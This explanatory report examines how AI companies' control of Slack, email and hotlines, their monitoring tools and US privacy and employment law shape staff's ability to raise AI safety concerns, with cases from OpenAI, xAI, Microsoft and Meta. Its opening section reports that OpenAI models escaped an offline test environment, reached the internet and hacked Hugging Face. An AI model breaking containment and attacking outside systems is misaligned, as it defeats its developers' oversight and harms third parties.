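# Employers' control of internal channels and employees' rights to voice AI safety concerns

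## What are internal channels, and why does it matter who owns them?

An internal channel is any means of communication inside a company that the employer owns or runs, such as email, shared documents, a compliance hotline or a workspace on the messaging app Slack. Who owns these channels matters more at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, than in most industries. A model can turn out to be dangerous before the public has any access to it, when only the people who build and test it can notice. They can usually describe what they have noticed only on their employer's systems, because the test results are stored there, the colleagues who could confirm or correct the concern work there, and confidentiality agreements restrict raising it elsewhere.

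AI models can be dangerous even during internal testing, as events at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, show. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment, connected to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general sued in November, alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI does not deny the attack itself, which it has called a "warning shot". Outsiders could not see the problem until the models reached another company's computers, so any earlier warning would have had to come from staff.

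Staff would most likely have given it on Slack. In July 2025 a former engineer wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that "everything, and I mean everything, runs on Slack" there, and recalled receiving about ten emails in total.

### Four kinds of channel

Suppose a team is about to launch a model without running an evaluation that the company's safety framework requires, such as a test of whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. An engineer on a neighbouring team notices that the evaluation was skipped.

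The obvious thing for her to do is ask about it in an open channel, meaning an internal channel for everyday work talk, such as a Slack channel, an email thread or a shared document. This is voice, which means raising a concern at work with someone who might act on it, and few people would think of it as whistleblowing. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) tells staff that safety concerns are often best discussed through "normal business channels", because judging them takes a lot of context. That is a fair reason, since the evaluation may have run last week under another name, and the people who know that may be in the thread. In the summer of 2026, Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, similarly used a Slack channel to share a link to a proposal that AI companies avoid designs whose reasoning humans cannot follow. The channel included two dozen staff, among them the chief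 scientist, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

If the engineer gets no answer, or doesn't want her name on the question, she can use a formal reporting channel, a route the company sets up for complaints with a stated procedure. OpenAI's formal channels are the Compliance team and the Integrity Line, a hotline introduced in April 2024 that accepts anonymous reports. A skipped evaluation is a suitable subject for a report, since the policy's first example of a safety concern is noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for testing models for severe harms. The framework also refers employees to the policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such documents, gave OpenAI's framework a low mark on this point because it guarantees neither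 anonymity nor freedom from retaliation (adverse treatment of a worker for raising a concern). The January 2026 policy offers an anonymous route and prohibits retaliation.

Suppose someone has weakened a safeguard, the filter that stops a model from writing attack code, because customers complained about refusals. An engineer wants to discuss this with a colleague without a manager reading their messages, so he writes to her on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time. If company policy does not permit Signal for work matters, he is using an unapproved channel and may have broken the policy whatever his message contains. OpenAI had not approved Signal, and it cited the app's use, among other reasons, when it dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers in autumn 2026. The two sides dispute the grounds for the dismissals.

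The engineer could also report the weakened safeguard to the government, through a channel the employer does not own. On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers who know of dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to come forward (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office takes such complaints through a confidential portal, according to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq, *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. OpenAI tells its staff that they may go to an outside authority at any time without notifying the company, and points them to the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline.

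Ownership still matters, because the company holds the evidence. The engineer can write to the attorney general from home, but the messages showing who loosened the filter and who objected are on the company's servers. OpenAI's policy treats taking its documents outside its IT system as theft "unless protected by law". An employee deciding what to attach to a report has to judge, possibly alone, what that exception covers.

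### What ownership allows

Whoever owns a channel can see the messages on it, set the rules for using it, close or moderate it, and search the record later. Each power has ordinary business uses, but also affects what an employee with a safety concern can safely do.

Employers often don't need surveillance to see what employees post. A manager who belongs to the launch channel can read the engineer's question as soon as she posts it, and so can everyone else there. This visibility is a major reason to use an open channel, since a concern that nobody senior reads is unlikely to change a launch, but it also attaches the engineer's name to the concern. OpenAI's Integrity Line, by contrast, is designed to limit what the employer can see. The company states that it cannot access the metadata (the technical traces around a message, as opposed to its contents) that would identify an anonymous reporter.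 Employees have to take that on trust, and a detailed report may reveal its author even without metadata.

The power to set rules also lets a company punish employees for how they communicate rather than for what they say. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include "using non-approved communication channels", creating or using alternative ones without authorisation, and exfiltrating internal information. Companies have good reasons for such rules. Frontier developers hold secrets that competitors would pay for, and a company cannot investigate a leak or answer a court's demand for records if its staff use disappearing messages for work. But the rules also apply to an employee who leaves the approved channel because he is afraid to use it. If the company then dismisses him, it can truthfully cite the rule he broke, and he will find it hard to show that the concern he raised was the real reason.

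An employer can close or moderate a channel by deleting it or, less drastically, by moving a discussion from a room of two hundred people to a room of six. The milder step may matter more, because it leaves the employee free to speak but changes who hears. Dismissal is the extreme case, because the company shuts off the account and the former employee loses the messages that would prove what they said and when.

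The company keeps those messages and can search them. Searching used to take enough work that a remark buried in years of chat had some practical protection, but software is removing that protection. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had worked on letting ChatGPT search a company's Slack messages and files, and that some customers had tested the feature before managers told the engineers that the integration was no longer possible. By August 2026 many people at OpenAI were connecting ChatGPT to Slack anyway, according to its president, Greg Brockman (quoted in Willison, 2026). With wider permissions, a tool that helps employees find test results would also help an investigator find the people who had complained about those results.

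The lasting record can also help the employee. A question posted in the launch channel has a date and a list of people who could have read it, and a company that expects litigation generally has to preserve such records. California's case against OpenAI depends partly on what the company knew about its models before July, and old internal messages are a natural place to look for evidence of that. An engineer who tries to protect himself by raising a concern in disappearing Signal messages also loses evidence that he gave a warning.

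### At-will employment and the First Amendment

These powers matter more because employees in the United States have no general right to speak their minds at work. The default is at-will employment, under which either side may end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Under that default, an employer could fire someone for repeatedly raising evaluations in the launch channel. California Labor Code *Section 2922* (2024) allows either party to end a job with no specified term by giving notice to the other. *Was it something I said?*, a report on employee speech from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, finds the same default in every state except Montana.

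The rule formally treats both sides alike, since the employee may also quit. A sought-after AI researcher can realistically do so, and the Economic Policy Institute counts being hard to replace among the things that protect people in practice. But quitting is a poor remedy for a safety concern, because a researcher who resigns over a dangerous model can no longer see the model or post in the channel where people are deciding what to do about it.

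A lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how the at-will default shapes a dispute. Devin Kim, a former engineer there, alleges that he repeatedly complained about missing safeguards on the chatbot Grok, that his supervisor rejected the complaints, and that the supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reported the suit in June 2026; xAI did not immediately comment. Under an at-will rule, Kim can't win just by proving that he was right about Grok or that his dismissal was unfair. He has to tie the dismissal to something the law forbids, so he pleads retaliation and wrongful discharge in violation of California law, and says he warned that the company's neglect of safety would lead it to commit unlawful acts.

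The First Amendment does not protect employees' speech against a private employer, because it restrains only government. In *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976), striking shoe-warehouse workers picketed their employer's shop inside a private shopping centre near Atlanta, and the centre's manager threatened them with arrest. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution gave them no right to picket there. It said that statute or common law might protect speakers against a private company, and it sent the case back to be decided under federal labour law alone.

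Later rulings have weakened a respectable argument that the First Amendment should cover a company's internal channels. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Court applied the amendment to a town owned by a shipbuilding company because the town worked like any other. If nearly all the talk in a company of several thousand people runs through one Slack workspace, the workspace might seem to be their town square. The Court used similar reasoning in 1968 to allow pickets in a shopping centre, but in *Hudgens* it said that decision was no longer law. *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) is closer to the case of a messaging system. A private operator of public-access television channels suspended two people from all its services after showing their film. They sued and lost because the Free Speech Clause bars only governmental abridgment of speech, as the law firm Faegre Drinker summarises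 the ruling. According to PEN America, a free-expression group, the majority reasoned that opening one's property for others to speak on does not by itself make the owner an arm of the state. If that holds for channels meant for the public, an employer's private workspace has little chance of counting as a public square.

Any right to raise a safety concern at work must therefore come from a statute (or from the exceptions that courts have built on public policy), from a contract, or from the company's own policy. Contracts help few people, because only about 6% of private-sector workers have a collective agreement, according to the Economic Policy Institute's 2022 figure, and employers can word their documents to avoid promising job security. A company policy may promise a great deal, but employees may not be able to enforce it. Statutes offer the most reliable protection, but they come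 with conditions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) names two common ones: the whistleblower must speak on a topic the law covers and must follow the established reporting protocol. Whether the law protects an employee can therefore depend on whether they raise a concern in a Slack thread, through a hotline or through an attorney general's portal, even if they word it identically.

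### The Right to Warn letter

Current and former AI company employees made these gaps a public issue on 4 June 2024, in an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Thirteen people signed it. Time counted eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign openly. The eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. It followed a public row over OpenAI's exit agreements. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign his.

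The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than anyone else about the risks of their systems, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and have only weak obligations to share what they know with governments. Employees could provide this information, but broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with their own employer, which might be the one neglecting the problem. The signatories wrote that existing whistleblower law was little help because it deals mainly with lawbreaking, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. For example, a developer that skipped an evaluation required by its own voluntary framework may not have broken any law in June 2024.

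They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may raise such concerns with those bodies or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets;
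4. not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, and the signatories softened it by agreeing that employees should first use an anonymous process once an adequate one exists. The letter leaves open who decides that a process has failed. If the employee decides, anyone on staff who loses patience can reveal the company's secrets, but if the company decides, the principle gives employees no real protection.

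OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, its spokesperson also pointed to the Integrity Line and a new Safety and Security Committee. Both belonged to OpenAI, so the reply did not address the complaint that employees could raise concerns only with the company. OpenAI has since partly addressed this. It published its reporting policy in October 2024, and the current version affirms the right to go to regulators and other public authorities but lists media leaks as misconduct.

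## What can a company see and do on the systems it owns?

A promise that staff may take concerns to a regulator protects them less if the company can work out who did so. An employer can retrieve most of what its staff write on ordinary workplace software, including direct messages, and can often see who opened which file. Slack, Google and Microsoft document these powers in their published administrator manuals. The manuals describe what a customer can switch on, and a given AI developer may use only some of it.

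### Messages, including deleted ones

Slack gives employers more access to messages on its more expensive plans. Slack's *Export your workspace data* says that workspace owners on the two cheapest plans can export public channels but not private conversations. On the next plan up, the owner can apply for a tool that also exports private channels and direct messages, and can then schedule weekly or monthly exports. The Enterprise plan adds an export of all of a named person's conversations. If the engineer from the launch channel grumbled about the skipped evaluation to a friend in a direct message, her employer could use these tools to obtain the message without asking either of them. Having access to the message does not by itself make it lawful for the employer to read it. Slack tells customers on the middle plan to have suitable employment agreements and policies and to follow the law,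 but leaves them responsible for doing so.

Google's equivalent, Vault, lets authorised staff search Gmail, Chat and Drive by person, date or keyword. It also covers messages to Google's Gemini chatbot, so an employee who asks their employer's assistant how to report a safety problem may leave a searchable copy of the question. Vault logs its users' searches, and Google says nobody can edit that log. In a later dispute, the log could show who searched for a complainant's messages and when.

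Deleting a message may hide it only from colleagues. Slack's paid plans keep everything by default. An employer with permission to export all conversations can set messages to disappear from channels after a fixed time and still receive them in exports. Legal holds preserve material for a lawsuit or investigation. According to Slack's *Create and manage legal holds*, one hold can cover up to 1,000 people, and it saves what everyone in their conversations wrote, even if the writer later edits or deletes it. Under a hold in Google Chat, a deleted message disappears from the user's view, but the employer can still search for it.

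Gaps in this record can hurt the employee. A Slack hold does not save messages from a deleted channel, and deleting a person's Google account permanently removes its data from Vault. A dismissed employee who may need those messages therefore has good reason to ask the company early, in writing, to preserve the account.

### Access logs and filters

An access log is a system's record of who opened, copied or sent what, and when. For a file in Google Drive, the log can show the email address of each employee who viewed, edited, copied or downloaded it, along with the time, device and internet address, according to Google's *Drive log events*. The log also records what people type into Drive's search box. According to Slack, its largest customers can export members' searches from the past 90 days and sort them by person. Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions* lists events such as viewing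 a file, looking into a public channel without joining it, and forwarding a message from a private channel. If an engineer searches for "whistleblower policy", the search may be logged before she has spoken to anyone.

The logs are also incomplete. Google does not log when someone prints a file in its own Docs format, and it does not log a download when someone attaches a Drive file to an email from Gmail. No access log can record someone reading over a colleague's shoulder or photographing a screen with a phone. These gaps matter most to people who leaked nothing, because the real source of a leak may not appear in the log.

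Some monitoring is automatic. Slack's *Anomalous events* lists alerts for people who download or share an excessive number of files, search in suspicious circumstances or delete a lot of messages. An employee who gathers evidence in one evening can set off the same alerts as someone stealing files.

Data-loss-prevention (DLP) filters check the text itself. Slack's version scans messages and text files for patterns that the employer chooses, and a match can alert an administrator, warn the sender or hide the message until someone reviews it. The ready-made rules look for credit card numbers, identity numbers and the keys that unlock software services. Administrators can also write their own rules, and one that looks for the code name of an unreleased model would catch both leaks and safety complaints that mention it. Slack's filter does not scan images, audio or video. Google's *About DLP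 for Chat* describes a similar filter that can block a message when someone tries to send it.

### Laptops and phones

An employer can record the screen of a company laptop. Microsoft sells an add-on that saves video clips of activity on Windows machines. An administrator could, for example, set it to keep the five minutes before and the ten minutes after someone downloads a particular file, or to record a chosen person continuously. As safeguards, the feature is off by default, two people must authorise a new recording policy, and the system can mask users' names. The employer decides whether to tell staff that recording is on. Signal encrypts messages as they travel between devices, but a screen recording can still capture any message open on the laptop.

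In 2026 Meta began logging its own staff to collect training data for its AI rather than for security. In April it started installing software on US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, as Roytburg (2026) reported, citing Reuters. A keystroke log can include text that a person typed and then deleted. On 22 June Meta paused the programme because sensitive employee data had become readable by anyone at the company, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the exposed tables held private conversations and performance data, and that staff wrote on internal forums that they had raised concerns when the tracking began. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had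 improperly accessed the data.

An employer can see much less on a personal phone, even one that runs its management software. Microsoft's *What information can my organization see when I enroll my device?* says that enrolling a phone in Microsoft's management product, Intune, does not expose personal information. According to a list on Microsoft's support forum, the organisation sees the owner's name and the phone's model, serial number and operating system, but not texts, photos, contacts or browsing history. Android phones can keep work apps in a separate profile. The employer can then view network activity and location from the apps in that profile but nothing in the personal one, according to Google's *What policies is my organization enforcing on my device?*. An employer can still ask for access to a personal phone. In September 2026, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers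 to unlock theirs, Hindustan Times reported.

### OpenAI's leak-tracing ChatGPT

In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff use a special version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, staff feed the text to the tool, which has access to internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. It searches for files and channels that contain the published information, then lists them and the people who had access to them.

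"Had access" could refer to everyone with permission to open a document, which might be hundreds of people, or only to those who did open it, usually a far shorter list. Palazzolo reports in *Source*, published by The Information, that the tool cross-references articles with access logs, which suggests the shorter list.

An investigator with the exports and logs described above could do all of this by hand. OpenAI was advertising for an "insider risk investigator" by January 2024, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. But a language model, unlike a keyword search, can match a journalist's paraphrase to the original message, and it could reduce the work enough that a company could search after every article.

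The account rests on one unnamed source, and it is unclear whether the tool has ever caught anyone. It is also unclear what makes this version special, though OpenAI engineers have presented an internal AI agent with access to Slack messages and Google Docs that could do the job. Outsiders would also want to know how often the tool identifies the wrong people, who has to approve a search and, most importantly, whether any rule limits it to press leaks. Its users could also enter an anonymous complaint, or a regulator's letter that paraphrases one. There is no report of OpenAI using it that way. The inquiry that led to the dismissals of Balesni and his two colleagues began when OpenAI tried to trace the source of a September article about a new model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. It is unclear whether security staff used the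 tool in that case.

### From 3,000 people to twelve

Such a search can narrow down who might have leaked information. In a hypothetical case, a newspaper prints a detail from one internal document at a company with 3,000 employees, the size The Information has given for OpenAI. The anonymity set, the group of people who could be the source, starts at all 3,000. The access log shows that 60 people opened the document, and a search of Slack shows that 12 of them also discussed it (both numbers are invented), which reduces the anonymity set to 12. If nothing else distinguishes these 12 people, each one's chance of being the source has risen from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 12.

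Each of the twelve is now 250 times as likely to be responsible, but eleven of them are innocent, so a company that dismissed one at random would very probably dismiss the wrong person.

Even these odds assume that the source is among the twelve, and the second step gives little reason to think so. People discuss documents at work because it is their job. A careful source might read the document and mention it to nobody, which would put her among the 48 people the Slack search removed. If there is a one in four chance that the source is outside the twelve, each of the twelve has about a 6% chance of being the source.

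Investigators will want to narrow down the twelve, and may be tempted to look at who has a record of dissent. Suppose three of them had criticised the company's safety decisions, and critics are twice as likely as others to leak. If the source is one of the twelve, each critic has a 2 in 15 chance of being the source, or about 13%. Each is still about 87% likely to be innocent, but has come under more suspicion for having spoken up. A company can use a list of this kind to decide whom to interview, but it needs further evidence to justify punishing anyone.

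The content of a safety concern can also identify its author, even without logs. Suppose someone reports anonymously that a test for biological-weapons risk used the wrong comparison group, which made the model look safer than it was. Perhaps four people at the company know how the team chose that group, and one of them objected in a meeting. Anybody who was in the room can guess who wrote the report. A hotline that strips out metadata, as OpenAI promises its own does, can't prevent this. The writer could avoid being identified by reporting only that "testing is being rushed," but a claim that vague is easy to dismiss and hard for an investigator to check.

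### Blocking and moderation

A company can filter its staff's messages, as Microsoft, which builds its own AI models, did in May 2025. After employees protested against its contracts with the Israeli military, staff noticed that emails containing "Palestine", "Gaza", "apartheid" or "genocide" were arriving hours late or not at all, as The Intercept (2025) reported from internal communications and employees' own tests. Microsoft acknowledged that it was trying to reduce what it called politically focused emails (Nolan, 2025).

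Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, explained the filtering by saying that people had sent political emails to tens of thousands of colleagues over a couple of days, and that a forum already existed for those who had opted in to such topics, The Express Tribune reported. An employer can fairly object to mass email, but a limit on the number of recipients would have dealt with it, whatever the subject. A keyword filter also catches messages sent to a single colleague, and it catches only the terms one side uses. Besides delaying email, Microsoft deleted some internal posts and asked the FBI for help in tracking the protests, according to *Microsoft allegedly asked FBI to track Gaza protests by employees* (Day and Ford, 2025).

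Microsoft's keywords were political, but the same filter would work on the name of a model or an evaluation. The sender might not find out for hours that the filter had caught the email. An engineer who emails a warning the day before a launch and gets no reply will probably assume that people read it and disagreed. Some editions of Google's software also let administrators delete or quarantine particular emails after delivery. Slack at least notifies people when an administrator deletes a message that its filter has flagged.

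### What the security case justifies

AI companies have serious reasons to monitor their systems. A frontier developer's most valuable asset is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the owner's safeguards, so preventing their theft is also a safety measure. Insiders are the people best placed to steal the weights or the secrets used to produce them.

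Two cases show that the threat is real. In March 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies. According to SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024), he avoided detection at first by copying company files into Apple's Notes app, converting them to PDFs and uploading those to a personal account. A colleague allegedly swiped his badge so that he seemed to be at the office while he was in China. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Reuters' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for planting covert recording device* reported that OpenAI had found the device plugged into the back of a television and said it used its internal AI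 models to identify who had planted it. The company had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

These cases strongly support some kinds of monitoring but only weakly support others. Ding's method is a reason to log who opens sensitive files and to watch for copies leaving laptops, perhaps even with screen recording triggered by a download. Reading other engineers' arguments about evaluations would not have caught him sooner. In the OpenAI case, the company found a device and then looked for the person responsible, which supports a search with a definite starting point. Legal duties to keep records justify storing messages, but they don't require anyone to read those messages until a court or regulator asks for them.

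Trade secrets are a hard case because a company may have to search employees' conversations to catch some leaks. Stealing a model's weights means moving a great deal of data, which a company can detect without looking at what anyone says, but a person can leak a model's architecture, meaning its internal design, in a sentence. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave "employee-like access" in October 2026 to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but told employees not to share model architectures because of the high risk of leaks.

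But safety researchers also need to argue about architecture, as Balesni did on OpenAI's Slack. A standing filter for messages about unreleased designs would flag researchers who object to a design along with anyone selling it. A search is much easier to justify on security grounds if it begins with a known leak, covers only the people who knew the secret, and needs a second person's approval. Microsoft already requires that approval before its software records an employee's screen, so an AI company could reasonably require the same before its security team searches employees' messages.

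## Is it legal for an employer to read employees' messages?

In the United States, an employer can usually read employees' messages legally if the messages are on a system the company runs or pays for and employees have agreed to a policy allowing it. The main federal statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA), which bans intercepting messages in transit. Part of it, the Stored Communications Act, bans accessing stored messages without authorization. Both bans have exceptions that cover most of what an ordinary employer wants to do.

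### Messages in transit

The first ban, in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), makes it a crime to intentionally intercept an electronic communication, punishable by up to five years in prison. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* limits interception to using a device to acquire a message's contents, meaning its substance. Congress removed the parties' identities and the message's existence from the definition of "contents" in 1986, so a log of who messaged whom falls outside the ban.

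Courts have narrowed the ban on interception further. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a person intercepts an electronic message only by acquiring it during transmission, so an employer that exports last week's Slack messages has not intercepted them. The ban still matters for live monitoring, such as a filter that scans messages as people send them.

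For live monitoring, employers rely mainly on consent. Federal law requires only one party's consent, so an employee who signs a monitoring policy in effect also lets her employer read what colleagues send her. California's Penal Code section 631 requires the consent of everyone in the conversation. This makes little difference for messages between employees, who have normally all accepted the same policy, but it matters when someone outside the company, such as a friend at another lab, emails an employee, because that person has not accepted the policy.

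Under the ordinary-course-of-business exception, telephone equipment that a business uses in the ordinary course of its work does not count as an intercepting device. Federal appeals courts disagree about how the exception applies even to telephone extensions, according to the Justice Department's *Definition—"Electronic, Mechanical, or Other Device"*, so a company would be unwise to rely on it to monitor Slack. A separate exception lets a provider's staff intercept messages when necessary to run the service or protect the provider's rights or property.

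The consent exception does not apply if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). California treats some dismissals that violate public policy as torts, so a whistleblower there could argue that her employer monitored her messages live in order to fire her unlawfully. She would have to prove that purpose, and the argument would not help her with messages the company read after they arrived.

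### Stored messages

The second ban, in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, makes it a crime to access a communications service without authorisation and obtain messages stored there. It does not apply to conduct that the service's provider has authorised. A company that runs its own email server is the provider, so it can authorise itself to read the messages stored there, whatever its reason.

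Slack complicates this because an outside company stores the messages. Slack authorises its customers to use the export tools, so an employer that uses them is not gaining unauthorised access. But the same statute generally requires a provider serving the public to have the consent of the sender or a recipient before handing over messages. A provider of storage or processing may instead rely on the consent of its customer, here the employer.

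In 2008 the appeals court that had decided *Konop* ruled that Arch Wireless, a pager company, had violated this restriction by giving a Californian city transcripts of a police officer's messages. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Employees' Right to Privacy in Their Electronic Communications* (2010) explains that the city paid for the service but was neither the sender nor a recipient of the messages. A signed policy largely removes this problem because it provides the sender's consent. That may be one reason Slack tells customers to have suitable employment agreements before they export private messages.

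An engineer might complain to a friend, in a Slack direct message, that the company skipped an evaluation. If her employer exports the message a week later, the employer has not intercepted it, because it had already arrived, or gained unauthorised access, because Slack supplied the export tool. Slack may release the message because she agreed to monitoring when she joined. The same agreement would probably cover a filter that read the message as she sent it.

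The employer's advantage covers only its own systems. In *Konop*, a pilot ran a password-protected website criticising his airline, and a vice-president got in by using other pilots' names. The court let the pilot's stored-communications claim proceed because only someone who had used the site could authorise someone else's access, and the lower court had not found that those pilots had used it. A manager who finds an employee's Gmail password saved on a returned laptop and logs in has a similar legal problem, since Google provides the account and the employee has not authorised the access.

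### When employees can expect privacy

An employee can also sue for invasion of privacy, but she generally has to show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the messages. The best-known case on messages is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), which concerned a public employer. Jeff Quon, a police sergeant, had signed a policy telling users to expect no privacy on city systems, and the department told officers that it also applied to their pagers. A lieutenant then said he did not intend to audit messages if officers paid for going over their monthly allowance. Quon went over and paid several times. The police chief then ordered transcripts to find out whether the allowance was too small for the work. In one month Quon had sent or received 456 messages during working hours, at most 57 of them about work, and some were sexually explicit.

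The Court ruled for the city without deciding whether Quon had a reasonable expectation of privacy. It assumed that he did but still found the search reasonable, because the chief had a legitimate work-related purpose, the department requested only two months of messages, and an investigator had removed those Quon sent off duty. The justices avoided a broad rule about workplace technology, but Kennedy observed that clearly communicated policies would shape how much privacy employees can reasonably expect.

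The Fourth Amendment, which Quon could invoke, limits only searches by government, so an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic would need a different claim. One option is the tort of intrusion upon seclusion, which requires an intrusion that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Another is the privacy right in California's constitution, which also binds private companies. A signed policy gives the employer a strong defence to both claims. In *TBG Insurance Services v. Superior Court* (2002), a California appeals court held that a man who had signed his employer's policy had no reasonable expectation of privacy even in the company computer he kept at home.

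An employer's policy can count even if the employer doesn't enforce it. Gina Holmes, an executive assistant, argued that her emails were private because, as far as she knew, nobody at her company ever checked them. Another California appeals court rejected this argument in *Holmes v. Petrovich Development Co. LLC* (2011). Justice Scotland compared her to a driver who thinks she may speed on an empty road because police seldom patrol it. He indicated that the result might have been different if the company had explicitly contradicted its own warning. A written assurance from management that nobody reads direct messages could therefore help an employee.

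### Messages to a lawyer

An employee who is thinking of reporting a danger may want legal advice first, and the law normally keeps such advice confidential. She can lose that protection by asking for it on a company system. In *In re Asia Global Crossing* (2005), a New York bankruptcy court set out four questions for deciding whether she has:

1. Does the company ban personal use of the system?
2. Does it monitor the employee's computer or email?
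3. Do third parties have a right of access to them?
4. Did it tell the employee about its policies on use and monitoring, or did she know anyway?

The court declined to find that employees had lost the privilege by using that company's email, because the evidence about its policies was unclear. Most frontier developers would probably have better evidence, at least on the second and fourth questions.

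In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer were privileged even though she had used a company laptop. Marina Stengart, a nursing director, had sent them through her own password-protected Yahoo account, not knowing that the browser saved copies of the pages she viewed. After she left and sued, the company's experts recovered seven or eight of the emails from the hard drive, and its lawyers read them. The court noted that the company's policy did not mention personal accounts and allowed some personal use. It added that even an unambiguous policy could not have given the company the right to read the emails, and that the company's lawyers had broken a professional rule by continuing to read them.

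Holmes lost on similar facts because she had used her company email account. The handbook she had signed banned personal email, compared email to a postcard and reserved the company's right to inspect any message. When she emailed a lawyer about pregnancy discrimination, the lawyer advised her within about an hour to delete their messages because her employer might claim access to them. She deleted them, but the company still used them at trial to argue that she had been annoyed rather than severely distressed. Justice Scotland compared her emails to consulting her lawyer loudly in the company's conference room with the door open.

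The account mattered more than the laptop in these two cases. But *Stengart* is New Jersey law, and *Holmes* did not settle what happens in California when an employee opens a personal account on a company laptop and the policy clearly covers such accounts. An AI researcher in San Francisco who wants legal advice about a safety report would be much safer using her own phone and account, away from any software that records her work screen.

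### Personal phones and accounts

California's Labor Code section 980 bars employers from requiring or asking employees to disclose passwords to their personal social media, open it in front of the employer, or hand over its contents. The statute's definition of social media includes email and text messages, so a private Signal conversation should qualify.

An exception removes much of this protection. An employer may still ask an employee to hand over personal social media that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct or lawbreaking, provided it uses the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding. A company that bans Signal for work can call using it the misconduct. The exception refers to content, not passwords, so it fits a request for a particular work conversation much better than a demand to unlock a phone and scroll through everything on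 it. The relevance requirement also gives the employee a reason to ask which messages the company wants and why.

Consent is a weak safeguard when an employee's job is at stake. The investigator may call the request voluntary, but an at-will employee knows she could be fired for refusing. Section 980 protects her from punishment only if the request she refuses is unlawful. American courts often accept consent that an employee gave to keep her job, although she can still argue that the investigator went beyond what she agreed to, for example by copying her phone when she had agreed only to show one conversation.

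The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied to employees' data at larger businesses since January 2023. These employers must tell staff what they collect and why, and may collect and use only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to that purpose. Employees can ask for a copy of their data and, with exceptions, for corrections or deletion. A dismissed engineer could use such a request to look for signs of an investigation, though the company may withhold some material, such as trade secrets. She usually could not sue if the company ignored her request, because the Act allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches and leaves other violations to public enforcers.

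### Notice laws and California's 2026 bills

Three states have laws specifically requiring notice of electronic monitoring. New York employers must give new staff written notice, obtain an acknowledgement and post the notice where employees can see it. Connecticut also requires written notice, unless the employer has reasonable grounds to think that employees are breaking the law or violating the company's legal rights, and that monitoring may produce evidence. Delaware employers must either give notice each day an employee uses the company's email or internet access, or give a single notice that the employee acknowledges.

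None of these laws limits what the employer may read once it has given notice. They do prevent some secret monitoring, and a warned employee can move a sensitive conversation elsewhere. But an employer would also use the acknowledgement that New York requires to show in court that the employee had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

California considered going further, but the law it passed is narrow. An earlier version of Assembly Bill 1331, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covered break rooms and gave workers a right to leave tracking tools behind when off duty. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 bans surveillance only in bathrooms, with a penalty of up to $500 per violation, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026). Its definition of a surveillance tool covers any system that collects employees' communications, which would include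 Slack's export tools, but an employer breaks this law only by using such a tool to watch people in a bathroom.

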